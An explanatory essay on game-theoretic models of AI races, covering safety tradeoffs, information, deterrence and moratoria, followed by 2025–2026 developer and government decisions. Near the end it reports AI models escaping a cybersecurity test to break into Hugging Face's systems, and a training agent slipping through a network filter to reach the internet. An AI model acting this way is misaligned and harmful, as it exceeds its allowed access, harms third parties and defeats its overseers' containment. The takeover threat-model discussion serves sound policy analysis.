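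In the public information case, where every team knows every other team's capability, the outcome depends on the gap between the top team and the runner-up, written Δ. Suppose enmity is 1 and the gap is 0.2. If the leader took every precaution, the runner-up could overtake it by reducing its own safety to just under 0.8. The runner-up would then have almost an 80 percent chance of success, whereas losing is worth nothing to it. The leader has to cut its own safety to stay ahead, and the runner-up can then cut further. This continues until the leader's safety is down to 0.2, when the runner-up could win only by giving up all its precautions, which would gain it nothing.

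With lower enmity, the runner-up gives up sooner, because it minds losing less. The general rule for the leader's safety, and the resulting risk of disaster, are:

s = Δ/e, or 1 if Δ is at least e

disaster risk = 1 − µ/(e(n + 1)) if µ is less than e

disaster risk = 1 − µ/(e(n + 1)) + (µ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n + 1)µⁿ) otherwise

The following table gives the risk of disaster in all three cases when µ is 1.

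| Teams and enmity | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0 | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.83 |

More enmity and more teams both raise the risk in every column. Enmity does so for any value of µ, but adding teams can lower the risk when information is private. In that case only weak teams take large risks, and when there are many teams the winner is unlikely to be weak. At a µ of 5 and an enmity of 0.5, for example, moving from two teams to five reduces the risk from 3 percent to about 1.3 percent.

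### Why knowing more can raise the risk

People usually expect better information to make a dangerous competition safer. In this model, the teams are safest when they know nothing.

A team that learns it is weak would probably not have won anyway, so it loses little by making its AI more dangerous, while any extra chance of winning is valuable. With two teams at maximum enmity, strong teams don't make up for this by being more careful. Each team's safety level is half its capability, so the strongest possible team chooses 0.5, the same as when it knew nothing about capabilities, and every other team chooses less.

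Strong teams don't choose more safety, because the weak teams have moved closer to them. Weak teams raise their scores by cutting precautions, so all the scores now fall within half the range they covered before. A team that cuts safety slightly therefore overtakes twice as many potential rivals as before, which gives strong teams a reason to cut as well.

Public information can make a race safer or more dangerous. If the leader is far ahead, everyone can see that chasing it is pointless, so it can be careful without risking its lead. With two teams, a µ of 1 and an enmity of 0.5, this happens in a quarter of races, and those races are completely safe. But if the teams are close, the information shows them how close they are, and both then know that a small cut in safety could decide the race.

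Public information is never worse than private information in the table, but it can be worse when skill matters more. With two teams at maximum enmity and a µ of 4, the risk is 8 percent with private information and 23 percent with public information. A dangerous winner requires both teams to be weak under private information, but under public information they only need to be close in skill, which two strong teams can easily be.

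The model covers only information about how capable the teams are, so it does not show that secrecy makes AI safer in general. It leaves out Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's concern that secrecy prevents outside experts from finding mistakes in a team's safety work. A company could in principle hide how close it is to a breakthrough and still publish its safety research. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that secrecy can get in the way of the trust that teams need to make agreements.

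### What the racing model leaves out

The model has no takeover stage. Once the winner has built its AI, a disaster either happens or doesn't, and nobody gets a chance to fight back. Enmity, information and the number of teams therefore affect the risk only by changing how careful the winner is before its AI is built.

We can connect this model to the formula U × D by treating 1 − s as U. With two teams and no information, raising enmity from 0.5 to 1 raises U from 0 to 0.5. This effect would be no smaller if the AI were too powerful for humans to resist. Armstrong and colleagues assume that the first AI will be very powerful, which is why the teams are so eager to finish first.

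The model covers only part of the upstream effect. Every race in it ends with somebody building the AI, so rivalry cannot change whether anyone does. It also doesn't include when the AI is built, so it leaves out the argument that racing reduces the time for alignment research. Yudkowsky and Soares would consider these omissions more important than anything the model includes.

In the model's equilibrium, the least careful team never wins. When each team knows only its own capability, the most capable team wins and is also the most careful. When teams know each other's capabilities, the leader is at least as careful as the runner-up. Reckless teams raise the risk by pushing the leader to cut corners to stay ahead. The model leaves out the unilateralist's curse, in which a reckless developer builds the dangerous system itself, because the curse requires developers to misjudge the danger, and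 teams in the model know exactly how dangerous their own AI is.

The model's least realistic assumption is probably that teams know their own safety level. Nobody can currently measure the chance that an AI project ends in disaster, so a team that thinks its safety level is 0.95 may really be at 0.5. The model also assumes that any team can achieve complete safety if it is willing to go more slowly. If nobody knows how to align a superintelligence, the highest achievable safety level might be 0.1, and even friendly teams would probably cause a disaster.

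Armstrong and colleagues call the model simple and list several ways to refine it. Its percentages are not forecasts, since nobody has measured µ or e for real AI developers. The model is better evidence that competition could lead sensible people to cause a disaster than that it will.

### Races that luck can decide

Later researchers changed many of these assumptions. In the racing model the highest score always wins, but research involves luck. Emery-Xu and colleagues give the weaker of two states some chance of winning. A state's chance depends on its lead in performance and on the "decisiveness" of the race, m:

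chance of winning = 1/(1 + exp(−m × lead))

In the model, m measures how decisive the race is. A state with a lead of 0.1 has a 52 percent chance of winning if m is 1, and a 99 percent chance if m is 50. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because giving up a little safety raises a state's chance of winning by more. This suggests that states might become less careful once it is clear how to build a technology.

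Luck also changes how information affects safety. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public information is riskier than private information only in highly decisive races. In less decisive races, a small advantage doesn't guarantee victory, so states that learn they are close to their rivals have less reason to cut corners. Having no information is still at least as safe as having private information.

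The historical examples that Emery-Xu and colleagues give show that beliefs about a rival can matter more than the facts. In the late 1950s, Soviet leaders exaggerated their stock of long-range missiles, and the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States responded with a rapid build-up. By 1961, when it learned the truth, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose this case to illustrate their model, so it doesn't test the model, but it does show that a state can race hard against a rival that is well behind.

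They also find that the race becomes more dangerous if the loser's precautions matter as well as the winner's. This assumption seems realistic for AI, since a company that finishes second may still have a system capable of attempting a takeover. Each state then controls only part of the overall risk, so being careful reduces the risk less but still slows the state down just as much. At maximum enmity and with no information, the safety level can fall by half if both states' precautions count equally.

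A larger lead always makes a race safer in the original model, but not in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, which models states that can deploy a technology before learning how to minimise its risks. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the lagging state is not very capable, the lagging state avoids the risky technology unless it catches up. Between bitter enemies, however, a wider gap increases the risk, according to Emery-Xu and colleagues' summary.

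### Races in which competitors can pay for recklessness or stop

In some models, developers have selfish reasons to be careful. In *To regulate or not* (2019), teams compete over many rounds. Those that ignore safety move faster and spend less, but they risk suffering a disaster themselves. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) adds a chance that others find out about a team's unsafe methods. If they do, nobody adopts the team's product and it earns nothing in that round.

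These models fit ordinary product failures better than a takeover. A company whose chatbot leaks customers' data may lose those customers to a more careful competitor. If the company's AI took over the world, the careful competitor would suffer just as much. The company also would not lose customers over a flaw that nobody discovered until the AI tried to take over.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) adds the possibility of a moratorium. Each of two countries chooses to race or to stop unsafe development, and a country that races has an 85 percent chance of avoiding disaster if it wins. A country gets 1 for a safe victory and 1 − W for a safe defeat, where W can vary and measures how much better it is to win than to lose.

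Suppose the countries are evenly matched, and each values winning at 1 and a disaster at 0. If each also values losing at 0, its expected value under a moratorium is 0.5, and it would gain by breaking the moratorium only if racing raised its chance of winning above 59 percent. If each values a safe defeat at 0.5, the threshold rises to 71 percent. Countries are therefore more likely to keep to a moratorium if losing the race would be tolerable, which is close to what Armstrong and colleagues found about enmity.

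In all but the many-round models, competitors make at most a few large choices. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), by contrast, two companies continuously adjust their speed while watching each other. Safety research advances at its own steady rate. Whenever the more advanced company is ahead of safety research, both companies risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. They can race at full speed or "pace" themselves by advancing only as fast as safety research.

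Three quantities determine what happens. The first is α, the rate at which a company's own progress raises its profits. The second, β, is the rate at which a rival's progress lowers them. Finally, g is the speed of safety research as a fraction of the companies' top speed. Fudenberg and Koh compare the danger of racing, expressed as an average rate of disaster, with two thresholds:

lower threshold = (1 − g)(α − β)

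upper threshold = (1 − g)α

Below the lower threshold, the companies cannot sustain a safe pace, because each gains too much by racing. Above the upper threshold, racing at full speed whatever happens is no longer an equilibrium. Between the two, the companies might either keep a safe pace or race. In one example in this range, keeping a safe pace is worth 0.40 to each company and racing is worth 0.34. But if one company expects the other to race regardless, slowing down for a while leaves it slightly worse off than racing at once, so both may go on racing even though both would prefer to stop.

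The distance between the thresholds is (1 − g)β, so the middle range, where the companies can get stuck, widens as a rival's progress does a company more harm. If it did no harm, β would be zero and the range would disappear. Rivalry therefore creates the trap, although below the lower threshold the companies race because they prefer the profits to the safety. Fudenberg and Koh count only the companies' own losses from a disaster, and companies that also cared about everyone else's losses would find it easier to hold back.

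Their model also reverses the racing model's conclusion about information. They consider companies that develop AI internally and reveal it only after a delay. In the middle range, a long enough delay can make a safe pace impossible to sustain, because a company can secretly build a large lead before its rival responds. In the racing model, teams choose their safety level once and cannot react to what they later see, so openness cannot help them hold each other to a safe level. Real AI developers can react, and Brundage notes that their decisions already shift the competitive balance within weeks or months. Fudenberg and Koh's case for openness is therefore more relevant to companies trying to slow down together.

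## The view that rivalry can make AI development safer

Rivalry can tempt developers to skip precautions, but it also gives them reasons to build a lead, show their products to the public, obstruct each other's projects and negotiate. Some researchers think these responses could lower U, the chance that a misaligned AI gets to attempt a takeover.

### Spending a lead on safety

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the United States should compete fiercely to stay ahead in AI, partly for safety. Rendall and colleagues quote his suggestion that a country with a healthy lead could "cash in" parts of it by doing extra alignment work while AI was improving fastest. A country with a narrow lead could not slow down without letting its rival overtake it.

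Carl Shulman, who co-wrote *Racing to the Precipice*, said in an interview with the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours that having two years rather than two months for alignment work could make an enormous difference once AI can automate AI research. He expects AI to improve much faster from that point, and thinks takeover becomes a real danger at about the same time. Governments would also be readier to act by then, because they would have clear evidence of how powerful AI had become.

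If AI systems made alignment work ten times faster, a developer that spent a six-month lead on safety would do as much research as would previously have taken five years. But the developer would have to trust research by the same kind of system it was trying to check.

Shulman did not support the 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause in AI development, partly because a pause would be more useful later. If only the most worried companies paused, the least worried would gain influence, and the race might be closer by the time AI became dangerous. But Shulman thinks the best situation might be an international deal to regulate the pace of progress, the second best a race between large international blocs with a clear leader, and the worst a close race between companies.

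One problem with relying on a country's lead is that its top company may be only slightly ahead of domestic competitors. Suppose the three best American companies are a month apart, and all of them are at least six months ahead of China. If the government made all three slow down together, they could delay for six months without falling behind China. Otherwise, the leading company could delay for only one month before another American company caught up.

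One country's lead over another may not last. Katzke and Futerman point out that China would keep pace if it could steal American research, and might attack the American project if it could not. China might hold off if it thought it could win the race itself, but then the race would be close and the United States would have no lead to use.

The leader must also choose to use its lead to work on safety. Rendall and colleagues object that Aschenbrenner assumed the United States would treat safety as an important goal, whereas the Trump administration has said it wants "global AI dominance" and has shown little concern for alignment. A government might also fail to realise that it is ahead, as the United States did during the missile race of the late 1950s.

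Aschenbrenner hoped that the United States could use its strong position to oversee an international safety regime. Mateusz, who wrote about AI races for the research group Convergence Analysis, doubts that a state can impose its will on a rival just by being much more powerful. The United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, but Mateusz counts all three wars as failures. Mateusz adds that a race might produce an AI that could take over or destabilise civilisation but could not give any state reliable control over the others.

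Racing for a lead also leaves less time for safety research. Suppose a race brings dangerous AI three years sooner and gives the winner a one-year lead, all of which it spends on safety. Researchers lose two years overall. The race improves safety only if that last year is more useful than the three earlier ones, which it might be if AI does most of the research. Shulman's argument is a good reason to prefer a race with a clear leader to a close one, but a much weaker reason to start a race.

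### Early release and public scrutiny

A company far ahead of its competitors can keep its best AI to itself, and the public may learn what the system can do only after something has gone wrong. Companies in a close race have less freedom to delay a release. The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) imagines two American companies only a month behind the leader. Its author expects such companies to race to market as well as in research, because they need money to keep building. People outside the companies would then encounter powerful AI sooner. The author thinks this would probably lead to more scrutiny of the companies and more resources for safety, reducing the risk of losing control of AI.

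The same essay warns that competition raises the risk of catastrophe, because it encourages companies to put more computing power into making AI capable and less into keeping it under control. The scenario is weak evidence that scrutiny would matter more than this pressure to cut corners, because its author deliberately gave the pressure little weight. The author's reason was that the leading company in *AI 2027*, which the scenario builds on, already spent only 3 percent of its computing power on alignment, so competition couldn't reduce that spending much. Competition could do more harm at a company that would otherwise have spent 20 percent.

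Scrutiny also has to change what developers do. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, predicts that even "warning shots", disasters that don't end humanity, will not slow a race to AGI, because the prize for winning will be as large as before. This prediction is more plausible for rival states than for companies in one country, because a government can respond to a disaster by imposing the same rules on all its companies, so that none falls behind by obeying.

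Commercial competition and rivalry between states may have opposite effects on openness, because a company needs customers while a military project may benefit from surprise. Early release is useful as a warning only if the system is too weak to attempt a takeover. Releasing one that is already strong enough could give it the access it needs.

### Rivals that watch and sabotage each other

Hendrycks and colleagues think rivalry could slow AI development because no great power will let another build superintelligence undisturbed. A rival's superintelligence would threaten a state's survival whether or not the rival kept control of it. States would therefore sabotage any project that seemed likely to succeed, and the threat of sabotage might deter their rivals from trying. Hendrycks and colleagues call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual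 assured destruction.

A state trying to sabotage a rival's project might first spy on it, then bribe or blackmail insiders to tamper with its training data. If that failed, it could openly attack the computer systems that cool a data centre or supply its power, and as a last resort it could fire missiles. Defending against all this would be hard. Spies and hackers could get into even an underground data centre, which Hendrycks and colleagues estimate would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one. They also estimate that moving a project underground could push its total cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars.

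If deterrence works, the most worried state sets the limit for everyone. This reverses the unilateralist's curse, in which the least careful developer decides for everyone. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the standoff to delay superintelligence and prevent many of the ways people could lose control of AI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also consider deterrence promising, because each side would slow the other down instead of speeding itself up.

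But a state has reason to sabotage any project that gets far ahead, whether reckless or careful. Attacks that stop a dangerous developer could therefore also prevent a careful one from gaining the lead that Aschenbrenner wants it to use for safety. Crude sabotage might also make an AI less safe, since a model trained on corrupted data could behave in ways its developers did not expect.

Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, breaks the prediction into three steps, with the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur:

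1. China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone builds superintelligence (about 70 percent likely).
2. If so, China takes action that delays American AI by at least six months (about 60 percent).
3. If China does both, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war (about 60 percent).

Multiplying these probabilities gives about a 25 percent chance that deterrence slows AI development by six months or more. The figures are one researcher's judgement. Delaney notes that the steps affect each other, since China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to retaliate.

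The second step faces several obstacles. China might fear a war, or believe that it could catch up by copying American AI. It might also never find the right moment to act, because the United States could build slightly larger data centres each year without any one step giving China as obvious a reason to intervene as a nuclear strike would. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine a state going to war with a nuclear power over activity that looks harmless. They think an attack would become more likely if a rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself.

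Deterrence could also fail by escalating into open conflict. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about a race to superintelligence in which states that fell behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to reduce this danger by agreeing in advance which actions would provoke which responses, putting data centres far from cities, and allowing inspections. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum worry that if data centres become too secure for spies and hackers, states could stop a rival only by threatening missile strikes, which would make the standoff dangerously unstable.

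Delaney points out that people who favour deterrence might want to avoid the strictest security for AI projects, so that rivals can monitor them and have less drastic options than missile strikes. But weak security makes it easier to steal a powerful model, and the thief might be less careful with it than its developer was.

### A halt out of self-interest

Rivals could also stop because each fears losing control of AI. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* describes conditions in which two selfish states would both keep to a moratorium. A state that wins by racing runs a 15 percent risk of disaster, while one that halts and still wins runs none. The paper bases the 15 percent figure on surveys of AI researchers.

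A safe victory is again worth 1 and a safe defeat is worth 1 − W, where W is the advantage of winning. If there is a disaster, both states get −C, where C is the harm from losing control. In the racing model, a disaster was never worth less than 0, but here C can be as large as the harm a state sees in human extinction.

Racing makes a state faster. How much this helps depends on σ (the Greek letter sigma), which represents uncertainty about how to build superintelligence. When σ is low, a small advantage usually decides the race. Suppose two states are evenly matched, σ is 0.1 and W is 1, so that a safe defeat is worth 0 and a mutual halt is worth 0.5 to each. If one breaks the moratorium, its chance of winning rises to 82 percent, but its AI may cause a disaster. Its expected value is then:

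0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15 × C)

If C is 0, this comes to 0.7, so the state does better by racing. The value falls as C rises, and drops below 0.5 once C reaches about 1.6. From that point, neither state gains by breaking the moratorium. The general formula for this threshold is:

C = W × L × (1 − exp(−(1 − s)/σ))/(1 − s) − 1

In the formula, s is the safety level of a racing state, here 0.85, and L is the state's chance of losing if both halt.

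A threshold of 1.6 is fairly easy to meet. A state with that value of C would still accept a nearly 40 percent risk of disaster to turn certain defeat into certain victory. Even a fairly reckless government might therefore keep to a moratorium if its rival did too.

Halting alone is much harder to justify. If both states race, the chance of disaster is 15 percent. If one halts, the chance falls only to about 12 percent, because the racing state will probably win. The halting state's chance of victory drops from 50 percent to 18 percent, so halting alone is worthwhile only if C is at least 8.9.

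The following table gives both thresholds for evenly matched states.

| Situation | C at which a mutual halt can last | C at which a state would halt alone |
|---|---|---|
| W = 1, σ = 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Losing is less bad (W = 0.7, σ = 0.1) | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| More uncertainty (W = 1, σ = 0.2) | 0.8 | 2.2 |

Below the first threshold, both states race. Above the second, both halt regardless of what they expect the other to do. Between the two, each does what it expects its rival to do.

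An unequal contest can end with only one state racing. Suppose σ is 0.1, W is 1, and the stronger state would win 88 percent of the time if both made the same choice. If C is between about 1.4 and 3.6, the stronger state halts and the weaker one races, because cutting corners is its best chance of catching up. The risk of disaster is then about 6 percent, versus 15 percent if both raced.

The paper argues that governments and the public increasingly see losing control of AI as very harmful. It cites expert warnings, the AI safety institutes that governments have founded since 2023, and a poll in which 64 percent of Americans said nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. This is good evidence of growing concern, but nobody can use it to calculate a value of C. C should also reflect how the few leaders who would make the decision judge the harm,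 and they may be thinking about the next election.

The model's biggest weakness is that its moratorium does not stop anyone from building superintelligence. If both states halt, one of them still wins, only more slowly and with no risk. Yudkowsky and Soares would deny that anyone could do this safely in the foreseeable future. Under a real ban, neither state would win. Suppose each state valued a world without superintelligence at 0.5, and a state that secretly broke the ban was certain to finish first. Breaking it would be worth 0.85 − 0.15 × C, so the ban would last only if C were at least 2.3 instead of 1.6. A ban would therefore require somewhat more fear than the paper suggests.

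### The Manhattan Trap

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman reach a similar conclusion by starting from the assumptions behind the case for racing. They grant for the sake of argument that the winner would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand the stakes and want to survive.

They argue that a decisive advantage probably requires extremely rapid progress, because other states would have time to catch up or interfere if AI improved gradually. But rapid progress also makes AI harder to control, because methods that work on one generation may fail on a far more capable one, and researchers would have little time to replace them. If control failed, the system could defeat the state's own army as well as any other.

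Even a state that avoided a war and kept control of its AI might not get what it wanted. An American project to protect democracy from China, for example, could end democracy in the United States, because the few people in charge of the superintelligence would have a decisive advantage over their fellow citizens as well as over foreigners.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a "trust dilemma" rather than a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing no matter what the other does, whereas in a trust dilemma, each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does too. In their example, each state gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0.

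With these payoffs, holding back requires very little trust. If q is the chance that the rival holds back, holding back is worth 10q and racing is worth 2q + (1 − q), so holding back is better if q is more than 1/9, or about 11 percent. This is why Katzke and Futerman think that even inspections that are far from perfect could prevent a race.

In the moratorium model, the confidence a state needs in its rival depends heavily on the payoffs. For evenly matched states with a W of 1 and a σ of 0.1, the same calculation gives 20 percent if C is 5, 48 percent if C is 3, and 79 percent if C is 2. If C is below 1.6, no amount of trust is enough and the states race. Katzke and Futerman's argument therefore holds for governments that greatly fear losing control, but not for those that want a decisive advantage and think they could easily control the AI.

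Fear of losing control may not stop a government from building superintelligence if it expects its rival to build it. Katzke and Futerman imagine that the United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 percent chance that China will build it if the United States doesn't. If American leaders consider Chinese superintelligence as bad as losing control, they will build their own. If inspections convinced them that the chance of China building it was only 5 percent, they would do better to wait.

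Katzke and Futerman are optimistic about such inspections because a superintelligence project would currently need enormous data centres, which satellites can see, and because states could protect their secrets during inspections by keeping the project separate from their other military computers. They concede that such data centres could become unnecessary if developers learned to spread training across many sites or needed far fewer chips. Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually make superintelligence possible on widely available hardware.

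Hendrycks and colleagues are more sceptical, arguing that militaries want the dangerous abilities a moratorium would forbid and that states will break any treaty not backed by the threat of force. But sabotage and agreement might work together. Delaney suggests that a China worried enough to attack American data centres would probably also accept limits on its own AI, which would make it easier for the United States to back down.

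### When the race has already begun

Tan doubts that fear of a shared disaster would stop a race already under way. In Tan's model, two players choose when to deploy AGI, and the first to succeed gets almost everything. A disaster would ruin both of them, whoever caused it. A player that expects its rival to deploy anyway faces the same harm from a disaster whether or not it waits. That harm therefore does not affect its decision, and making the disaster ten times worse would not persuade either player to wait.

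Tan's conclusion conflicts with the moratorium model, where a state halts if C is high enough, even if its rival races. The results differ because one state's restraint makes the world slightly safer in the moratorium model, by about 3 percentage points when the states are equals. A very large C makes that small gain enough to justify halting. If restraint did not reduce the danger at all, Tan's conclusion would hold however large C was.

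*A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, reached a more hopeful result. According to Tan, it found that two states can settle on safe development if the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of coming first. Tan attributes the disagreement to timing, since the paper considers states that have not yet started racing and can still choose to cooperate. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, likewise found that adding cumulative existential risks to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation.

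Tan's remedies are to make developers pay heavily for unsafe deployment and to make the winner share the prize. Liability is hard to enforce against a state, and nobody could collect damages after human extinction. Sharing the prize would reduce W, and a lower W also makes a halt easier to sustain in the moratorium model. States would probably find it easier to promise to share the prize while neither was confident of winning.

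## What developers and governments did under competition in 2025 and 2026

In 2025 and 2026, AI companies and governments faced choices like those in these models. Companies had to decide how careful to be when competitors might be less careful, and how much outside checking to allow. Governments had to decide whether to slow their own companies down while a rival state was also building AI. Two leading companies made their safety commitments weaker or more conditional with competitors in mind, but one of them also stopped important training runs twice in two months.

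### Safety policies that refer to competitors

The leading AI companies publish policies that list the dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if a model has them. The 15 April 2025 version of OpenAI's policy, the Preparedness Framework, covers three kinds of ability: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, hacking, and improving AI itself. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a model with a "High" ability. If a model has a "Critical" ability, OpenAI must stop developing that model until the company has specified safeguards strict enough for that level.

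The "Marginal risk" section of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) makes an exception for cases where another company develops or releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards" in that area, but it must first rigorously confirm the facts and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the other company, "to avoid a race to the bottom on safety". The accompanying announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), uses the shorter wording "we may adjust our requirements" and lists the same conditions.

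Critics objected to the exception within a day (Fortune, 2025). The Decoder noted that the new framework followed reports that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. OpenAI said it was relying more on automated tests because it could now improve its models more often.

The requirement to stay more protective than the careless company does limit the damage. Two companies that both followed this rule could not keep lowering their protections in response to each other, because neither could go below the other. But both could lower them to just above the level of the least careful company in the industry.

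The reasoning behind the exception also applies better to some dangers than to others. If a rival's chatbot already explains how to make a virus, a second chatbot doing the same adds little danger. But a second misaligned AI could add a lot, because either one might attempt a takeover. OpenAI's condition about overall risk would then forbid weaker safeguards, provided OpenAI had estimated the risk correctly.

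Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors, had promised to pause training if its models became too capable for it to control. It rolled back that promise in February 2026, as Axios reported in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The reasoning Axios quotes concerns a case where "one AI developer paused development to implement safety measures". Anthropic withdrew a general promise, whereas OpenAI's exception applies only after a particular competitor has been careless.

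Both companies were writing about other developers rather than about states, so the pressure was commercial. The changes are good evidence that companies feel this pressure but weaker evidence of how they behave, because a company can reserve the right to lower its standards and never use it.

### The argument that China will not stop

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made a similar argument about China on 8 September 2026, when he rejected calls to slow down: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." He added that if China pulled ahead on AI, "nothing else matters" (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026, *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race*).

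In the racing model, a government that believed this would have an enmity close to 1 and would accept almost any risk of disaster to avoid losing. Bessent was also certain of what China would do. With Katzke and Futerman's payoffs, an 11 percent chance that the rival would hold back is enough to make holding back worth it, but a government that puts the chance at zero has no reason to propose restraint.

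President Trump has written "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and Rendall and colleagues report that his administration is among the critics of regulation who cite the risk of losing ground to competitors. This pressure comes from competition between states, but companies use the same language. In an August 2026 essay, Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, stressed the importance of actions that "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals".

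### OpenAI's August pause

Some people inside the companies wanted to develop AI more slowly. In September 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". Two days later Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned, accusing both companies of racing to superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, thought the company was trying its best but agreed with Coxon about the danger, and put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent.

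By then OpenAI had stopped some of its work. During the summer, its models had escaped from a cybersecurity test and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for the test, but nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. In early August, OpenAI also delayed a different model, Astra, because it might be dangerously good at hacking.

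On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning (training by reward) that prepares its models for release. Its largest planned training run of this kind remained on hold, along with much of the research on Astra, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Smaller training runs, other research and product work continued. OpenAI said it had "incurred great cost" in improving its safeguards, Fortune reported (2026). One continuing cost was a new monitoring system, which added about 20 percent to the computing cost of the work it covered. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* gives that figure and also reports that Anthropic said it did not need to slow down, so OpenAI paused without any assurance that its competitor would do the same.

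On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI rated Astra Critical for cybersecurity, the first of its models to reach that level. It released the model two days later, less than four weeks after the news of its delay. OpenAI's framework had called for a halt at the Critical level until the company had specified strict enough safeguards, so the episode suggests that a written commitment can still affect a company's behaviour when competition is intense. But OpenAI itself decided when the safeguards were good enough, and it was still rewriting the framework in August.

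### The September pause

The next pause was broader. An AI agent in training was supposed to search a stored copy of the web, without access to the live internet. On 20 September, it found a gap in the filter meant to block outside addresses and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI's safety argument for the training run had assumed that the model could not get online.

OpenAI stopped that run. It then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and all use of those models with tools, until it had fixed the gap and tested the system further, as IANS reported in *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). During the pause, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to document the safety of any advanced reinforcement learning run before continuing it. Work resumed on 1 October. Since then, OpenAI has run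 its most advanced training without live internet access and has used its strongest models to look for weaknesses in their own containment, according to *Managing frontier AI risk*.

These pauses are evidence against the simple claim that competitors never slow down. OpenAI paused some of its training for about two weeks in August and more of it for eleven days in September, while Anthropic and others kept working. But both pauses followed a visible failure, and in the first case the victim was another company, so they don't show that a company would stop because of a danger it only suspected. A developer whose agents break into other people's systems can expect lawsuits, lost customers and new laws, so stopping may be good business. This pressure depends on somebody noticing the problem, as it does in the models where reckless developers risk getting caught.

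Pausing may also have been less of a sacrifice for OpenAI than it seems. Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that by 11 September the company was so short of computing power that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. A company that pauses training can use some of the same chips to serve customers.

### Attempts to slow down together

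In August 2026, the commentator M. G. Siegler compared the AI industry to a Formula One race under a yellow flag, when every driver has to slow down and nobody may overtake. He conceded in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (2026) that AI companies had no formal agreement of this kind. Without one, a company that slows down can still fall behind its competitors. Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, thought that keeping humans in charge would take more than "a unilateral temporary pause", as Axios reported in *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026).

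OpenAI's leaders seemed to agree. At a staff meeting in September, chief executive Sam Altman raised the possibility of a voluntary pause coordinated with competitors, though Siddiqui reported that agreement might be difficult. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* also cast doubt on whether all the leading developers could agree on how to pace the technology.

On 30 November OpenAI proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each limit. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the company said its pause had put it at a competitive disadvantage and that a developer that holds back alone can fall behind. OpenAI did not say where the first limit should be or what evidence would be enough to pass it. Until developers settle those questions,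 they can support the idea without knowing what they would have to give up.

The pressure on OpenAI to resume was mainly commercial, but rivalry between countries makes an agreement harder. In *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI wrote that competition between companies drives progress and that countries have a growing stake in having the most capable systems. A deal among American companies would address the competition between companies but not the rivalry between countries.

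### Outside review and three dismissals

Competition might also make companies secretive. The evidence on this is also mixed, and two of the main events involve METR, a group that evaluates AI models.

Anthropic claimed that, as of July 2026, the risk of its models causing catastrophic harm through misalignment was low. In October, METR published its *Review of the ‘Misalignment in high-stakes settings’ section in Anthropic’s Risk Report*. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. That reason weakens as models become more capable. METR also called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

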